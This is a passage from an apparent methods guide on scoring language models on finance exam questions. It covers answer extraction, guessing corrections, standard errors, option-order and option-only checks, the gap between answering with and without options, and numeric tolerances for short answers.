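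The length allowed for a reply also matters. Nie and colleagues cut off each answer at 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That is enough for a letter but not for calculating a coverage ratio, so their scores show what a model can answer almost immediately. Kuang and colleagues used the same limit. Stanishevskii and colleagues let models that could reason do so before answering, at a medium setting. A score of 66% under the 64-token limit and one of 88% with reasoning therefore can't show how much models have improved, especially since the questions also differ.

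### Reading the answer

One of the two main ways to read a model's choice is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the marker can add "Answer:" to the end of the prompt and record the most probable letter. If A has 0.41, B has 0.38 and C has 0.05, the marker records A. This method takes little compute and always yields an answer, but the model has to answer without first working through the question.

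The alternative is to let the model write and then find the letter that it states. A program can search for patterns such as "the correct answer is C", or another language model can read the reply and extract the choice. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared these methods on eight small models, of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and three general benchmarks. These are the average scores on one of them, a corrected set of 5,700 exam questions in 57 subjects:

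| Prompt | Search for patterns | Most probable letter | Extraction by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 57.8 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Reason first, then answer | 57.6 | not possible | 60.3 |
| Answer in a fixed format, no reasoning requested | 57.7 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| Five solved examples | 60.3 | 60.5 | 60.7 |

When a program searches the replies for answer patterns, asking for reasoning appears to make no difference compared with the fixed format (57.6 against 57.7). When a model extracts the answers from the same replies, asking for reasoning raises the score by more than 2 points. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned replies, and the program marked those as wrong.

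The scoring method can change a model's score on a single test by more than the averages show. Given only the question and options on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% by pattern search, 85.2% by extraction and 87.0% by most probable letter. Reasoning first can also lower a score. On the 57-subject benchmark, Llama-2-7B scored 44.4% by most probable letter, but after reasoning it scored 43.7% by extraction and 37.7% by pattern search. Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score under both extraction and pattern search, so the gap between the two models ranged from about 28 points to as much as 37, depending on the scoring method.

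Reasoning helped most in science and mathematics, where the average score by extraction was 47.2% with reasoning and 43.6% with the fixed format. In the humanities, both averages were 55.0%. Finance includes both kinds of question, and reasoning would probably help with ratio calculations but not with questions about who must register with a regulator.

To see which method was most accurate, four people read 1,000 replies and recorded the answer each model intended. When models reasoned before answering, the better extraction model's agreement with the human readers was about 90, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Pattern searching scored 84, and the human readers' agreement with each other was 97.

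Extraction models sometimes make the mistake of answering the question themselves. Molfese and colleagues gave one extraction model replies that listed all the options and said that one was correct without saying which, so the right output was "no valid answer". On a set of school science questions, the extraction model chose a letter 68% of the time anyway, and 82% of those letters were correct. A tested model that gives vague replies could therefore get credit for questions that the extraction model answered.

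Newer and larger models probably follow format instructions more reliably, so these gaps may be smaller today, though not necessarily gone. In FINESSE-Bench, where GPT-5.2 grades every reply against the key, GPT-5.4 scored 73.2% at Level 1, while its predecessor GPT-5.2 scored 87.4%. Before concluding that the newer model is worse at finance, a tester would want to read a sample of the answers marked wrong and check that they are.

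A reasonable procedure is to let the model reason, ask for the letter alone on the last line, and have a program read only that line. The length limit needs to be high enough for the model to finish, since 10 of the 250 reasoned replies in the sample that people read were cut off before reaching an answer. The tester should separately report how many replies the program could not read and check some of them by hand.

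### Turning marks into a score

Suppose a model answers 45 of 60 three-option questions correctly, which is 75%. Some of those were probably luck. If the model knows a fraction s of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, then with k options its expected score is p = s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives the usual chance correction:

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score can be corrected for guessing with the formula (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). A model that answers 45 of 60 three-option questions correctly has an accuracy of 75%, which becomes (0.75 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 62.5%. Deducting half a mark for each wrong answer gives the same result, since 45 − 15 × ½ = 37.5, which is 62.5% of 60. For questions with k options, the deduction is 1/(k − 1) of a mark. *STEER-ME* (2025), a microeconomics benchmark, uses this deduction. *MuseBench* (2026), an arts benchmark, applies the formula to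 each question separately because its questions have different numbers of options. An accuracy of 75% becomes 66.7% with four options and 50% with true-or-false questions.

If every question has the same number of options, correcting for guessing lowers the models' scores but doesn't change their ranking. Guo and colleagues gave 260 FinEval questions to three students who had never studied finance or security, and they scored 35.1% on finance and 26% on security. With four options, these scores become about 13% and 1%, much closer to what one would expect of people who don't know the subject. Three financial experts scored 84.9% on finance, or 80% after correction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 73.9% becomes 65%, but the comparison is loose because the models' figures match their scores on a larger sample, while the people seem to have answered a smaller and easier one.

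The correction assumes that a model guesses at random among all the options. A model that can rule out one of three options and then guesses will be right half the time, so it keeps some credit after the correction. Some teachers would call that fair, since ruling out an option takes knowledge.

CFinBench shows why the score expected from guessing must be calculated for each test. Questions with one right option and questions with several each count for 40% of its score, and true-or-false questions count for 20%. On questions with several right options, a wrong choice scores zero and an incomplete answer earns partial credit. A model that picks one letter at random for every question can expect 25% on single-answer questions, 20% to 25% on multiple-answer questions and 50% on true-or-false questions, or 28% to 30% overall. The best score of 66% is less impressive when compared with that result.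 The finance model FinMA-7B scored about 23%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that many of its replies broke the rules or were unreadable.

Testers can also let models decline to answer. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared ordinary marking with several alternatives from education on 31 models and three general benchmarks. Deducting marks for wrong answers and giving zero for abstaining changed the ranking of models very little. Asking models to eliminate wrong options, or to keep trying until they were right, changed it more.

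Under another scheme, the model gives a confidence level with each answer. At level 3 a right answer gains 3 points and a wrong one loses 6, at level 2 a right answer gains 2 and a wrong one loses 2, and at level 1 a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses nothing. Level 3 gives the highest expected score only if the model is more than 80% likely to be right. This scheme suits finance, where a confident mistake can cost far more than an admission of doubt, and it works with existing questions.

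The score also depends on which questions happen to be chosen. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), so for 75% on 60 questions it is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60), or about 5.6 points. The 95% range is roughly 64% to 86%. Correcting for chance lowers the score to 62.5% and raises the standard error to about 8.4 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends more than 100 questions for this formula, so 60 is rather few.

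The standard error is larger still when questions come in groups. If the 60 questions are based on 15 company cases, a model that misreads one case may lose four marks at once. At worst, the test contains only 15 independent pieces of evidence and the standard error is 11 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard-error formula for grouped questions, which is needed for exams like CFA Level II.

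Comparing two models is easier if both answer the same questions. In the earlier example of 82% against 79% on 200 questions, the 3-point gap has a standard error of 4.0 points if the models answered separate samples of questions, so it could easily be due to chance. But if they answered the same 200 questions and disagreed on only 10, and the better model was right on 8 of those, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The gap is then just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

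Published rankings often don't show whether the gaps between models are statistically significant. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large general exam benchmark, and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models were not. On the exam-style part of FINESSE-Bench, the top three models got 1,979, 1,976 and 1,971 of 2,255 questions right. These scores are too close to separate the three models, so price or another test would be a better basis for choosing among them.

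### Reading the score skill by skill

Two models with the same total score can be good at different things. Kuang and colleagues built a method called FinCDM to show this. It borrows from cognitive diagnosis, a branch of educational testing that estimates which skills a pupil has mastered. They gave each of 30 models the 210 CPA questions ten times.

The method starts from two tables. X records which questions each model answered correctly, and Q records which concepts each question tests. An algorithm searches for a small number of hidden skills that explain both tables, so that X ≈ EU and Q ≈ EV. E measures how much each question depends on each hidden skill, U measures how strong each model is in each skill, and V describes how the skills relate to the named concepts. Combining U and V gives an estimate of how well each model has mastered each concept.

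Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro both scored 84%. Gemini did better on leases and on contingencies (possible future liabilities such as lawsuits), while Doubao did better on long-term investment, financing and working capital. A lessor might therefore reasonably choose Gemini, and a corporate treasury might choose Doubao.

Kuang and colleagues also counted the concepts each model had mastered, meaning that its estimated probability of mastery was above 0.9. GLM4 came first with 40 of 70 concepts, although it got only 63% of the questions right, while Gemini had 33. As a rough check, suppose each question tests one concept and mastery means getting all three of a concept's questions right. GLM4 would then have got only about 12 of the other 90 questions right, while Gemini would have got about 77 of the other 111. Most banks would prefer Gemini, which does fairly well even on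 concepts below the cut-off. The mastery estimates may also follow the actual marks only loosely.

The hidden skills reproduced 94% of the marks in X, which shows that the first table fits well but does not directly test the mastery estimates. As a second check, the researchers looked at two concepts that Claude 3.5 had apparently not mastered and found that it had answered all six questions on them wrong. Five auditing experts, who had not seen the original labels, mostly agreed on which concepts those questions tested.

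The test's main weakness is that it has only three questions per concept. A model that would answer 80% of all lease questions correctly gets all three right only about half the time, and asking the same three questions ten times does not solve this. Even with 30 questions on leases, a score of 75% would have a standard error of about 8 points. A bank that wants a reliable score by topic should therefore pick the few topics that matter to it and write many more questions on each.

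## Checking whether the options give the answer away

The chance correction in the previous section removes only the marks expected from blind guessing. A model can also gain marks by ruling out an option that would be false whatever the question, using the fact that one option looks unlike the rest, or calculating a wrong number and picking the nearest option. These marks stay in the score, but the model can't earn them when a banker asks the same question without a list of options.

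Researchers have four ways to measure how much the options help a model. They hide the question and show only the options, change the order of the options, replace the right answer with "none of the others", or ask the same question without options.

### Hiding the question

To run this check, the tester deletes the question, keeps its options and asks the model to choose one. With three options, random guessing scores 33% on average, so a score well above that means the options contain information about the answer.

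In the CFA question about performance fees, for example, a reader who understands these funds can reject option A (deal by deal, favouring the investors) from the options alone, because fees paid deal by deal favour the manager. The other two options are each true of some funds, so the reader would still have to guess between them.

Asking a model to guess only finds the clues that this model happens to notice. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a model to look for them. They took Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and taught it to pick the right answer from the options alone. If a benchmark had a separate training set, they used that. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test and scored the model on the other half. The model never saw a question, and these are some of its scores:

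| Benchmark | Chance | Score without the question | Source of the wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | Mostly human exams |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% | MMLU's own, plus more written by GPT-4 Turbo |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% | Experts working with a language model |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 50% | 83% | Its authors, who had cut the options to two to remove an earlier shortcut |

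The trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four. This is probably because options written by GPT-4 Turbo differ from the exam writers' options in ways that a small model can learn. Filtering out bad questions doesn't always help either. The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag made up of questions that models found hard to guess from the options.

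Some finance tests have model-written options too. For *A Role-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for Financial Education Question Answering with LLMs* (2025), researchers collected 3,532 questions from an education website and had OpenAI's o4-mini write three wrong options for each free-response question. They told it to keep the options reasonably similar to the right answer, but a trained model might still be able to tell them apart.

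The 41% on MMLU-Pro is a warning about the question set, but it does not mean that 41% of every model's marks there are undeserved. Chandak and colleagues trained their model on this benchmark, and the same model scored only 23% when they simply asked it to guess. A model that could use a clue may also ignore it once it has the question. Testers need other checks to find out whether a given model uses the clues.

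A model that chooses correctly without seeing the question is not always taking a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. To separate the two cases, Balepur and colleagues ask three strong models to choose an answer and then guess the question. Another model compares the guess with the real question. If the answer is right but the guessed question is wrong, they flag a shortcut. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 82% of these judgements.

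This refinement matters for professional exams, where the options often name the topic. Picking option C in the fee question and guessing that the question was about American waterfalls requires some knowledge of finance, while picking C because only C mentions the manager requires none.

Better reasoning seems to make models better at picking the right answer from the options alone. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and let them reason at length without seeing the questions. Every reasoning model (one trained to write out a chain of thought before answering) beat every ordinary model. The best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. Harder distractors reduced the effect for most models but did not remove it, and two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro's options than on MMLU's.

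### Changing the order of the options

The tester asks each question several times, rotating the options by one place each time so that every option appears once in every position. The tester records the text of the chosen option because its letter changes with the order. A question flips if the chosen text changes with the order, and the flip rate is the share of questions that flip.

The three-option question about Marlow's coverage ratio is asked with its options in three orders: 1.25, 2.00, 3.00, then 3.00, 1.25, 2.00, then 2.00, 3.00, 1.25. A model that calculates the ratio picks 1.25 each time, answering A, B and C in turn. A model that always answers A picks 1.25, then 3.00, then 2.00. A test that used only the first order would mark both models correct.

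Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, ran this check on 1,140 MMLU questions with four fairly small models:

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% |

Even the better models changed their answer on about a fifth of the questions. Accuracy and stability do not always improve together. When Hanna and Feng asked the models to reason first, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose 7 points and its flip rate fell 7 points. Llama's accuracy rose 6 points, but its flip rate barely changed.

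*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), which covers a wider range of 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, found that more accurate models were also more stable, with a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. This is partly arithmetic, because a question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K orderings. With average accuracy A, the flip rate therefore cannot exceed K(1 − A), so a model that is right 90% of the time on three-option questions can flip on at most 30% of them. But the correlation also held where this limit had no effect. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model assigned nearly equal probability to its top two options. This fits an explanation that *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) offered for older models, that a model unsure between its top options picks one based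 on its preference for certain positions.

Many researchers summarise order effects in one bias score, the standard deviation of the shares of answers that go to each letter. Ok and colleagues showed that over a full set of rotations this score is exactly the flip rate multiplied by the skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when the options are reordered, and the skew measures how unevenly its answers to those questions fall on the letters. Suppose a model flips on 20 of 100 three-option questions and always answers A on those 20. Its skew is 0.471, so its bias score is 0.20 × 0.471 = 0.094. A model that flips on 60 questions with a skew of 0.157 gets the same score. A bank would much prefer the model that flips on 20, so the flip rate is more useful to report.

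A tester can reduce order effects by combining a model's answers over several orders. One common method multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. It removed about a third of the flips, but partly by making the model choose the same wrong option every time, so a low flip rate is a good sign only when accuracy is also high.

The order of the options probably matters little for the strongest models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options of the American law school admission test for eight reasoning models and found no meaningful effect on their scores. A bank that wants a small, cheap model to sort thousands of documents has more reason to check whether order affects the results.

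Shuffling also causes problems for options that refer to other options, such as "All of the above", which makes no sense at the top of the list. Hanna and Feng found 78 questions with options like this in their MMLU sample, and in 37 of the 41 cases where such an option was the right answer, it was in position D. A tester should reword these options or leave the questions out. Shuffling the options also does not detect the clues from the previous subsection, because a model that picks the odd one out can do so in any position.

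### Replacing the right answer

In this check, the tester replaces the right option with "none of the other answers". A model that works out the answer should choose the replacement, while one that picks whichever option looks most familiar will choose a wrong one.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the correct answer to each question, which left 68. All six models did worse on the altered questions than on the 68 originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The drops ranged from 9 to 38 percentage points. With so few questions the estimates are rough, and the 95% range for DeepSeek-R1's drop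 is 3 to 19 points.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns more than on reasoning. That may be true, but the models may instead have reasoned soundly and avoided "none" because they had learned that exam writers seldom make it the right answer. The test also couldn't detect a habit of choosing "none", since it was the right answer to all 68 altered questions and a model that always chose it would have scored 100%.

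Raman and colleagues used a fairer design. In four-option questions, they replaced the right answer with "none" a quarter of the time and a wrong answer otherwise, so "none" was right as often as any other option. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none" in 58% of the questions where it was right and avoided it in 94% of the others, so it did not pick "none" indiscriminately. When shown only the options, the reasoning models picked "none" 56% of the time, often because they reasoned that it was a trick question. The phrase is itself a clue, so testers should include it as a wrong option as well as a right one.

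*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) puts the answers to many questions into one shared list, deletes the right answers to some of them, and lets the model match a question to nothing. This design measures two kinds of error. The false-answer rate is the share of questions without a right answer in the list that the model answers anyway, and the false-abstention rate is the share of the other questions that it declines. Suppose a credit test has 200 questions and the tester deletes the answers to 50. If the model answers 20 of the 50, its false-answer rate is 40%, and if it declines 15 of the other 150, its false-abstention rate is 10%. False answers are usually the bigger concern for a lender.

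In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) took English questions in the style of the CFA exams and Chinese questions in the style of accountancy exams. They removed a fact needed for the answer, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method, and replaced the option marked correct with "none of the above". Five general-purpose models lost 16 to 29 percentage points on the English questions and 36 to 47 on the Chinese ones. GPT-5.1-mini, for example, fell from 89% to 68% in English and from 68% to 31% in Chinese.

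These drops are hard to interpret because the questions were missing information before the replacement. "None of the above" is now right for two reasons, and a model could fail by overlooking the missing fact or by favouring a familiar option. A cleaner test would use the complete questions. The open models GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and DianJin-R1-32B each have the same scores before and after the replacement, to two decimal places and in both languages, which may mean that the same results appear twice.

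The most useful part of the study tests the models' explanations. GPT-OSS-120B chose "none of the above" on 89% of the English questions, but identified the missing fact in its explanation on only 21%. Fin-R1-7B, a small finance model, chose it on about 85% and identified the missing fact on 43%. Scoring only the chosen letters would therefore favor GPT-OSS-120B, even though it identified the missing fact less often.

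### Removing the options

The most direct check is to ask the same question with and without its options. The difference between the two scores is the format gap.

Many exam questions don't work without their options. For example, "Which of the following is a liability?" would have many correct answers. Raman and colleagues removed questions that mentioned their options or were incomplete sentences, which cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Chandak and colleagues had people check that each question was specific enough and had only one answer. They lost more than half of their questions, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. A finance test would probably lose many questions on ethics and regulation and keep most of its calculation questions.

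Rewriting the questions keeps more of them usable. *DianJin-R1* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to rewrite a Chinese finance exam question without options. The new question must test the same point and have one clear answer. Testers should also ask the rewritten question with options, because otherwise the two scores would reflect a difference in wording as well as format.

Chandak and colleagues measured how well different ways of marking agree with a rule-based program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal, whose verdicts they treated as correct. They used Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured agreement on individual questions with Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements it gave the model credit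 for an answer the model could not produce itself. Answer matching, in which another model compares the written answer with the key, reached 0.97.

In another test, the model saw each option separately and had to say whether it was correct. This gave a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but agreement between the two methods was only 0.43. The average was nearly right because errors in both directions cancelled out. Such a test would mislead a bank that wants to know which kinds of question a model gets wrong.

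A rule-based program can't judge answers written in words, so Chandak and colleagues had people mark 800 replies from four leading models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions. Answer matching agreed with the human markers about as well as they agreed with each other, and multiple choice agreed with them far less.

Removing the options also changed the rankings. On the questions that work without options, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while some open models fell, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune the models that moved up to suit conversation, where users don't supply a list of answers. On GPQA-Diamond, which had looked nearly solved, scores fell by more than 20 points and the best model reached 60%.

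**How much of the gap is luck.** Some of any format gap comes from ordinary guessing, which Raman and colleagues remove with this formula:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

The measure called exploitation is E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (1 − 1/k), where A_MC is the accuracy with options, A_FT is the accuracy with free text, and k is the number of options. If a model gets 80% of three-option finance questions right with the options and 60% without them, then E = (0.80 − 0.333) − 0.60 × 0.667 = 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

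A model that can answer 60% of the questions unaided and guesses blindly among three options on the other 40% should score 60 + 40 ÷ 3 = 73.3% with options. The model actually scored 80%, so guessing explains two thirds of the original 20-point gap and leaves 6.7 points unexplained.

E includes legitimate help as well as exploitation. The options may show whether the answer should be a ratio or a percentage, or how far to round it. In Raman and colleagues' test, a model also lost marks for giving more digits than it had right. Part of E may therefore reflect unclear questions or strict marking.

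Raman and colleagues found that whether multiple choice is a good proxy for open-ended testing depends mostly on when the model reasons. When models saw the options before reasoning, those above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher than they did without options. Picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them.

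The inflation mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before seeing the options. In this version, the model works out an answer to the question alone, then sees the options and must choose a letter immediately. Multiple choice was then a good proxy for free answers. The method doesn't work properly on many reasoning models, because they can't answer without thinking again and they use that thinking to re-examine the options. Raman and colleagues could test the Qwen3 models properly only because users can switch off the models' reasoning.

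The previous section's procedure, in which the model sees the options while it reasons and gives its letter on the last line, is therefore fine for testing whether the model knows the syllabus. To support a claim that the model calculates correctly, a test should show the options only after the reasoning or not at all.

A gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores on calculations might come from strict marking, luck or mistakes in the answer key. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested all three explanations on 670 atmospheric science problems. Each problem had a version with four options, where the model gave a letter, and a version without options, where it had to write a short program to calculate the answer. The program's result counted as right if it was within 5%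 of the answer key.

To check whether strict marking caused the gap, Ran and colleagues re-marked the calculated answers, accepting anything within 10% and then within 20%. A 20% margin would be useless for marking the Marlow question, since it would accept any ratio from 1.00 to 1.50 when the contract requires 1.20. But a margin that wide would close the gap if near misses caused it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose only from 60.0% to 61.9%.

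Ran and colleagues applied the usual correction for guessing to the scores with options, which lowered Gemini's from 94.5% to 92.7%. That was still 30.8 points above its score without options, 61.9%. Across six models, the gap ranged from 20 to 39 points. The researchers tested three of the models in both versions and took the scores with options for the other three from the benchmark's original makers.

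They then looked for mistakes in the answer key. The 670 problems came from 67 templates, and 19 of the templates had faulty keys. Removing those templates raised scores without options by 6 to 18 points, but scores with options by only 2 to 6. When the key is wrong, a model that calculates the true value loses the mark, whereas a model with options may still choose the keyed answer. The remaining gap between the two formats was 12 to 27 points. A finance tester who finds a large gap should therefore check the key before blaming the model.

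Having to write a program also adds difficulty. On a separate set of problems, the stronger models scored within about 3 points of each other whether they wrote a program or worked in prose, so the added difficulty can't explain much of their gap. For the weakest models, the measured gap is probably too large.

The models' replies show one way the options helped. A model often calculated the same wrong value in both versions, then picked the nearest option when it had options. This could also happen in the Marlow example, where a model that doesn't subtract tax gets (40 − 11) ÷ 20 = 1.45. Given the options 1.25, 2.00 and 3.00, it would choose 1.25 and be marked correct.

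Ran and colleagues' chance correction gives a larger gap than Raman and colleagues' formula. If a model scores 80% with three options and 60% without, the correction lowers the 80% to 70%, leaving a gap of 10 points, while the formula gives 6.7. Both are right, but the 10 points are the extra share of questions the model seems to know when it sees the options, and the 6.7 points are the effect on its test score. With three options, the second figure is always two thirds of the first. Comparing published gaps therefore requires knowing which calculation the researchers used.

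In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models lost an average of 31.3 points on medical questions when the options were removed. The options made small models look closer to large ones than they were, and models with extra medical training seemed to depend on the options more than general models did. A finance model trained on exam questions could easily have the same weakness.

The gap was smaller in a test of commercial chatbots that can search the web. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 850 pairs of answers to one day's questions about news stories, with and without options. Without options, the best systems lost 11% to 13%, and the average loss was 16% to 17%. One plausible reason is that these questions mainly require finding the right article, and a list of options helps less with that than with a long calculation.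 The studies also used different models and ways of marking, which may explain some of the difference.

### What anyone has checked in finance

Published evidence on finance questions is thin:

| Check | Evidence on finance questions | What the other evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the question | No published score for a finance benchmark appears to exist | Clues are likely, especially where a model wrote the wrong options |
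| Change the order | No published flip rate appears to exist | A small effect for the strongest models, a larger one for small models |
| Replace the right answer | Dai and colleagues, on questions with a missing fact | Scores would probably fall on complete questions too, by an unknown amount |
| Remove the options | The microeconomics questions in Raman and colleagues' study | A gap is likely, probably larger for calculations than for recall |

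Nie and colleagues reordered the options in CFinBench to keep models from relying on memorised answers, but they used only one new order, which isn't enough to measure how often a model's answer changes with the order. The CFA Level III exam has both multiple-choice and essay questions, but they are different questions, so comparing the two scores doesn't show the effect of removing the options.

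The microeconomics questions come from *STEER-ME*, and their answers are numbers or formulas. They resemble the calculations in a finance exam much more than its questions on ethics or portfolio advice. They made up only one of the study's 15 benchmarks, so the overall results are weak evidence about economics in particular.

Existing finance studies often test models in a way that inflates scores. One prompt in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), which covers CFA Level III, tells the model to think step by step and then evaluate each of the three options, noting why it could be right or wrong. This encourages the model to reason from the options. Stanishevskii and colleagues note that elimination and features of the options can make a task easier, and they added numerical and short-answer questions to their benchmark partly for this reason.

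The gap between scores with and without options depends on the model, the subject and the way of marking, and no one knows its size for CFA questions. The medical and atmospheric results therefore don't justify subtracting 30 points from a published CFA score. But a score of 88% with the options visible does not show that the model would answer 88% of the questions correctly without them, or even the 82% that remains after the usual correction for guessing.

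A bank can measure the gap itself, since most of the checks need only a few hundred questions. Training a model to find clues in the options takes thousands, which a set such as *FinExam-10K* (2026) could supply. It has 10,198 questions on the CFA exams and a risk-management qualification.

Suppose the bank asks the model 200 three-option questions in both formats and, as in the earlier example, it gets 80% right with options and 60% without. It is right in both formats on 114 questions, only with options on 46, and only without them on 6. The 20-point gap then has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 6.7 points that guessing can't explain have a standard error of 2.7, which gives a 95% range of roughly 1 to 12 points. The bank could conclude that the options help this model more than guessing alone would, but it would need more questions to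 estimate how much more.

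## Marking short answers against a key

Short-answer questions in finance mostly ask for a number, a label from a fixed list or a fact from a document. The answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones. A bank that asks several models for Marlow's operating margin may get "12.4%", "0.124" and a paragraph that ends "so roughly 12 per cent". Someone has to decide in advance which of these count as correct, and the decision can change a score by tens of points.

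### Numbers

Suppose Marlow had sales of $193.4 million this year and $200 million last year. Its operating profit, which is EBITDA less depreciation, was $24 million this year and $28 million last year. The question asks for this year's operating margin, and the key is 12.4%. Four models reply 0.124, 12%, 12.41% and 14.0%. The last figure is last year's margin.

| Marking rule | 0.124 | 12% | 12.41% | 14.0% |
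|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same characters as the key | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Within 1% of the key, percentages not converted | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Percentages converted, numbers identical | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Percentages converted, within 0.2% | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Percentages converted, within 1% | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Percentages converted, within 5% | right | right | right | wrong |

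An exact character match marks all four replies wrong, including 12.41%, which is more accurate than the key (24 ÷ 193.4 is 12.4095%). The tester should therefore store the unrounded value. Whether 12% should count as correct depends on how much precision the bank needs, so the question should state the required precision.

The tolerance in these rules is a limit on relative error, which is the gap between the reply and the key divided by the key. BizBench, a 2023 set of business and finance calculations, allows 1%. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) allows only 0.2%. A sensible tolerance is wide enough to allow for rounding but narrower than the error from the smallest real mistake. In one *FinanceReasoning* question, a hedge fund starts with $120 million and earns 35%. The manager takes 2% of the year-end assets and 20% of the remaining profit above a 5% hurdle, which leaves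 the investor a net return of $32.21 million. A model that leaves out the hurdle gets $31.01 million, which is 3.7% too low but would be marked right under the 5% tolerance that Ran and colleagues used for atmospheric science.

The wrong-year reply fails every rule in the table only because the two years' margins are far apart. If last year's margin had been 12.5%, the reply would have passed with a 1% tolerance.

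Very tight tolerances can also reject answers that differ from the key only because of rounding. Marlow's margin fell by 1.59 percentage points, but someone who subtracts the two rounded margins gets 1.6. These answers differ by 0.6%, so a 0.2% tolerance would mark one of them wrong. A relative tolerance doesn't work when the key is zero or close to it, so the tester needs an absolute one, such as 0.05 points either way.

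Units, scale and signs need rules of their own. A program that treats 12.4 and 0.124 as the same answer may also accept "0.124%", which is a hundred times too small. FinanceMath, another set of finance calculations, ignores units and signs, so it marks a profit of $24 million and a loss of $24 million as the same answer. But marking signs strictly can be unfair. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) includes a case where the model gave a signed difference and the key held the absolute one. Questions can also be ambiguous. The answer to "By how much did the margin fall?" could be 1.6 percentage points or 11.4% of last year's margin. The best remedy is to state the unit, scale, sign and number of decimals in the question. A model that ignores those instructions loses the mark, and the tester should count such losses separately from wrong calculations.

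### Calculations over a company report

In *FinQA* (2021), Chen, Chen and colleagues collected 8,281 questions that eleven finance professionals wrote about pages from S&P 500 earnings reports. The professionals also wrote each calculation as a program of up to five steps, choosing from ten operations such as adding, dividing and averaging a table row.

A question about the navigation company Garmin asks how the number of shares vested (the shares that employees gained the right to) changed from 2005 to 2006. For each year, the page gives the total value of the shares vested, 8,249 and 9,413, and the average value of an option granted, $9.48 and $20.01. The program divides each total by that year's average and subtracts, so 470 − 870 gives a fall of about 400. The key fixes this method as well as the number, though an accountant could object that the shares vesting in 2006 were probably part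 of earlier grants with other values.

Chen and colleagues mark both the result and the steps. Execution accuracy is the share of questions where the model gets the right final number. Program accuracy is the share where the model's steps are mathematically equivalent to the expert's, so adding two figures in a different order makes no difference. They warn that execution accuracy is too generous, because a model can reach the right number by luck, and that program accuracy is too harsh, because some questions have several correct programs.

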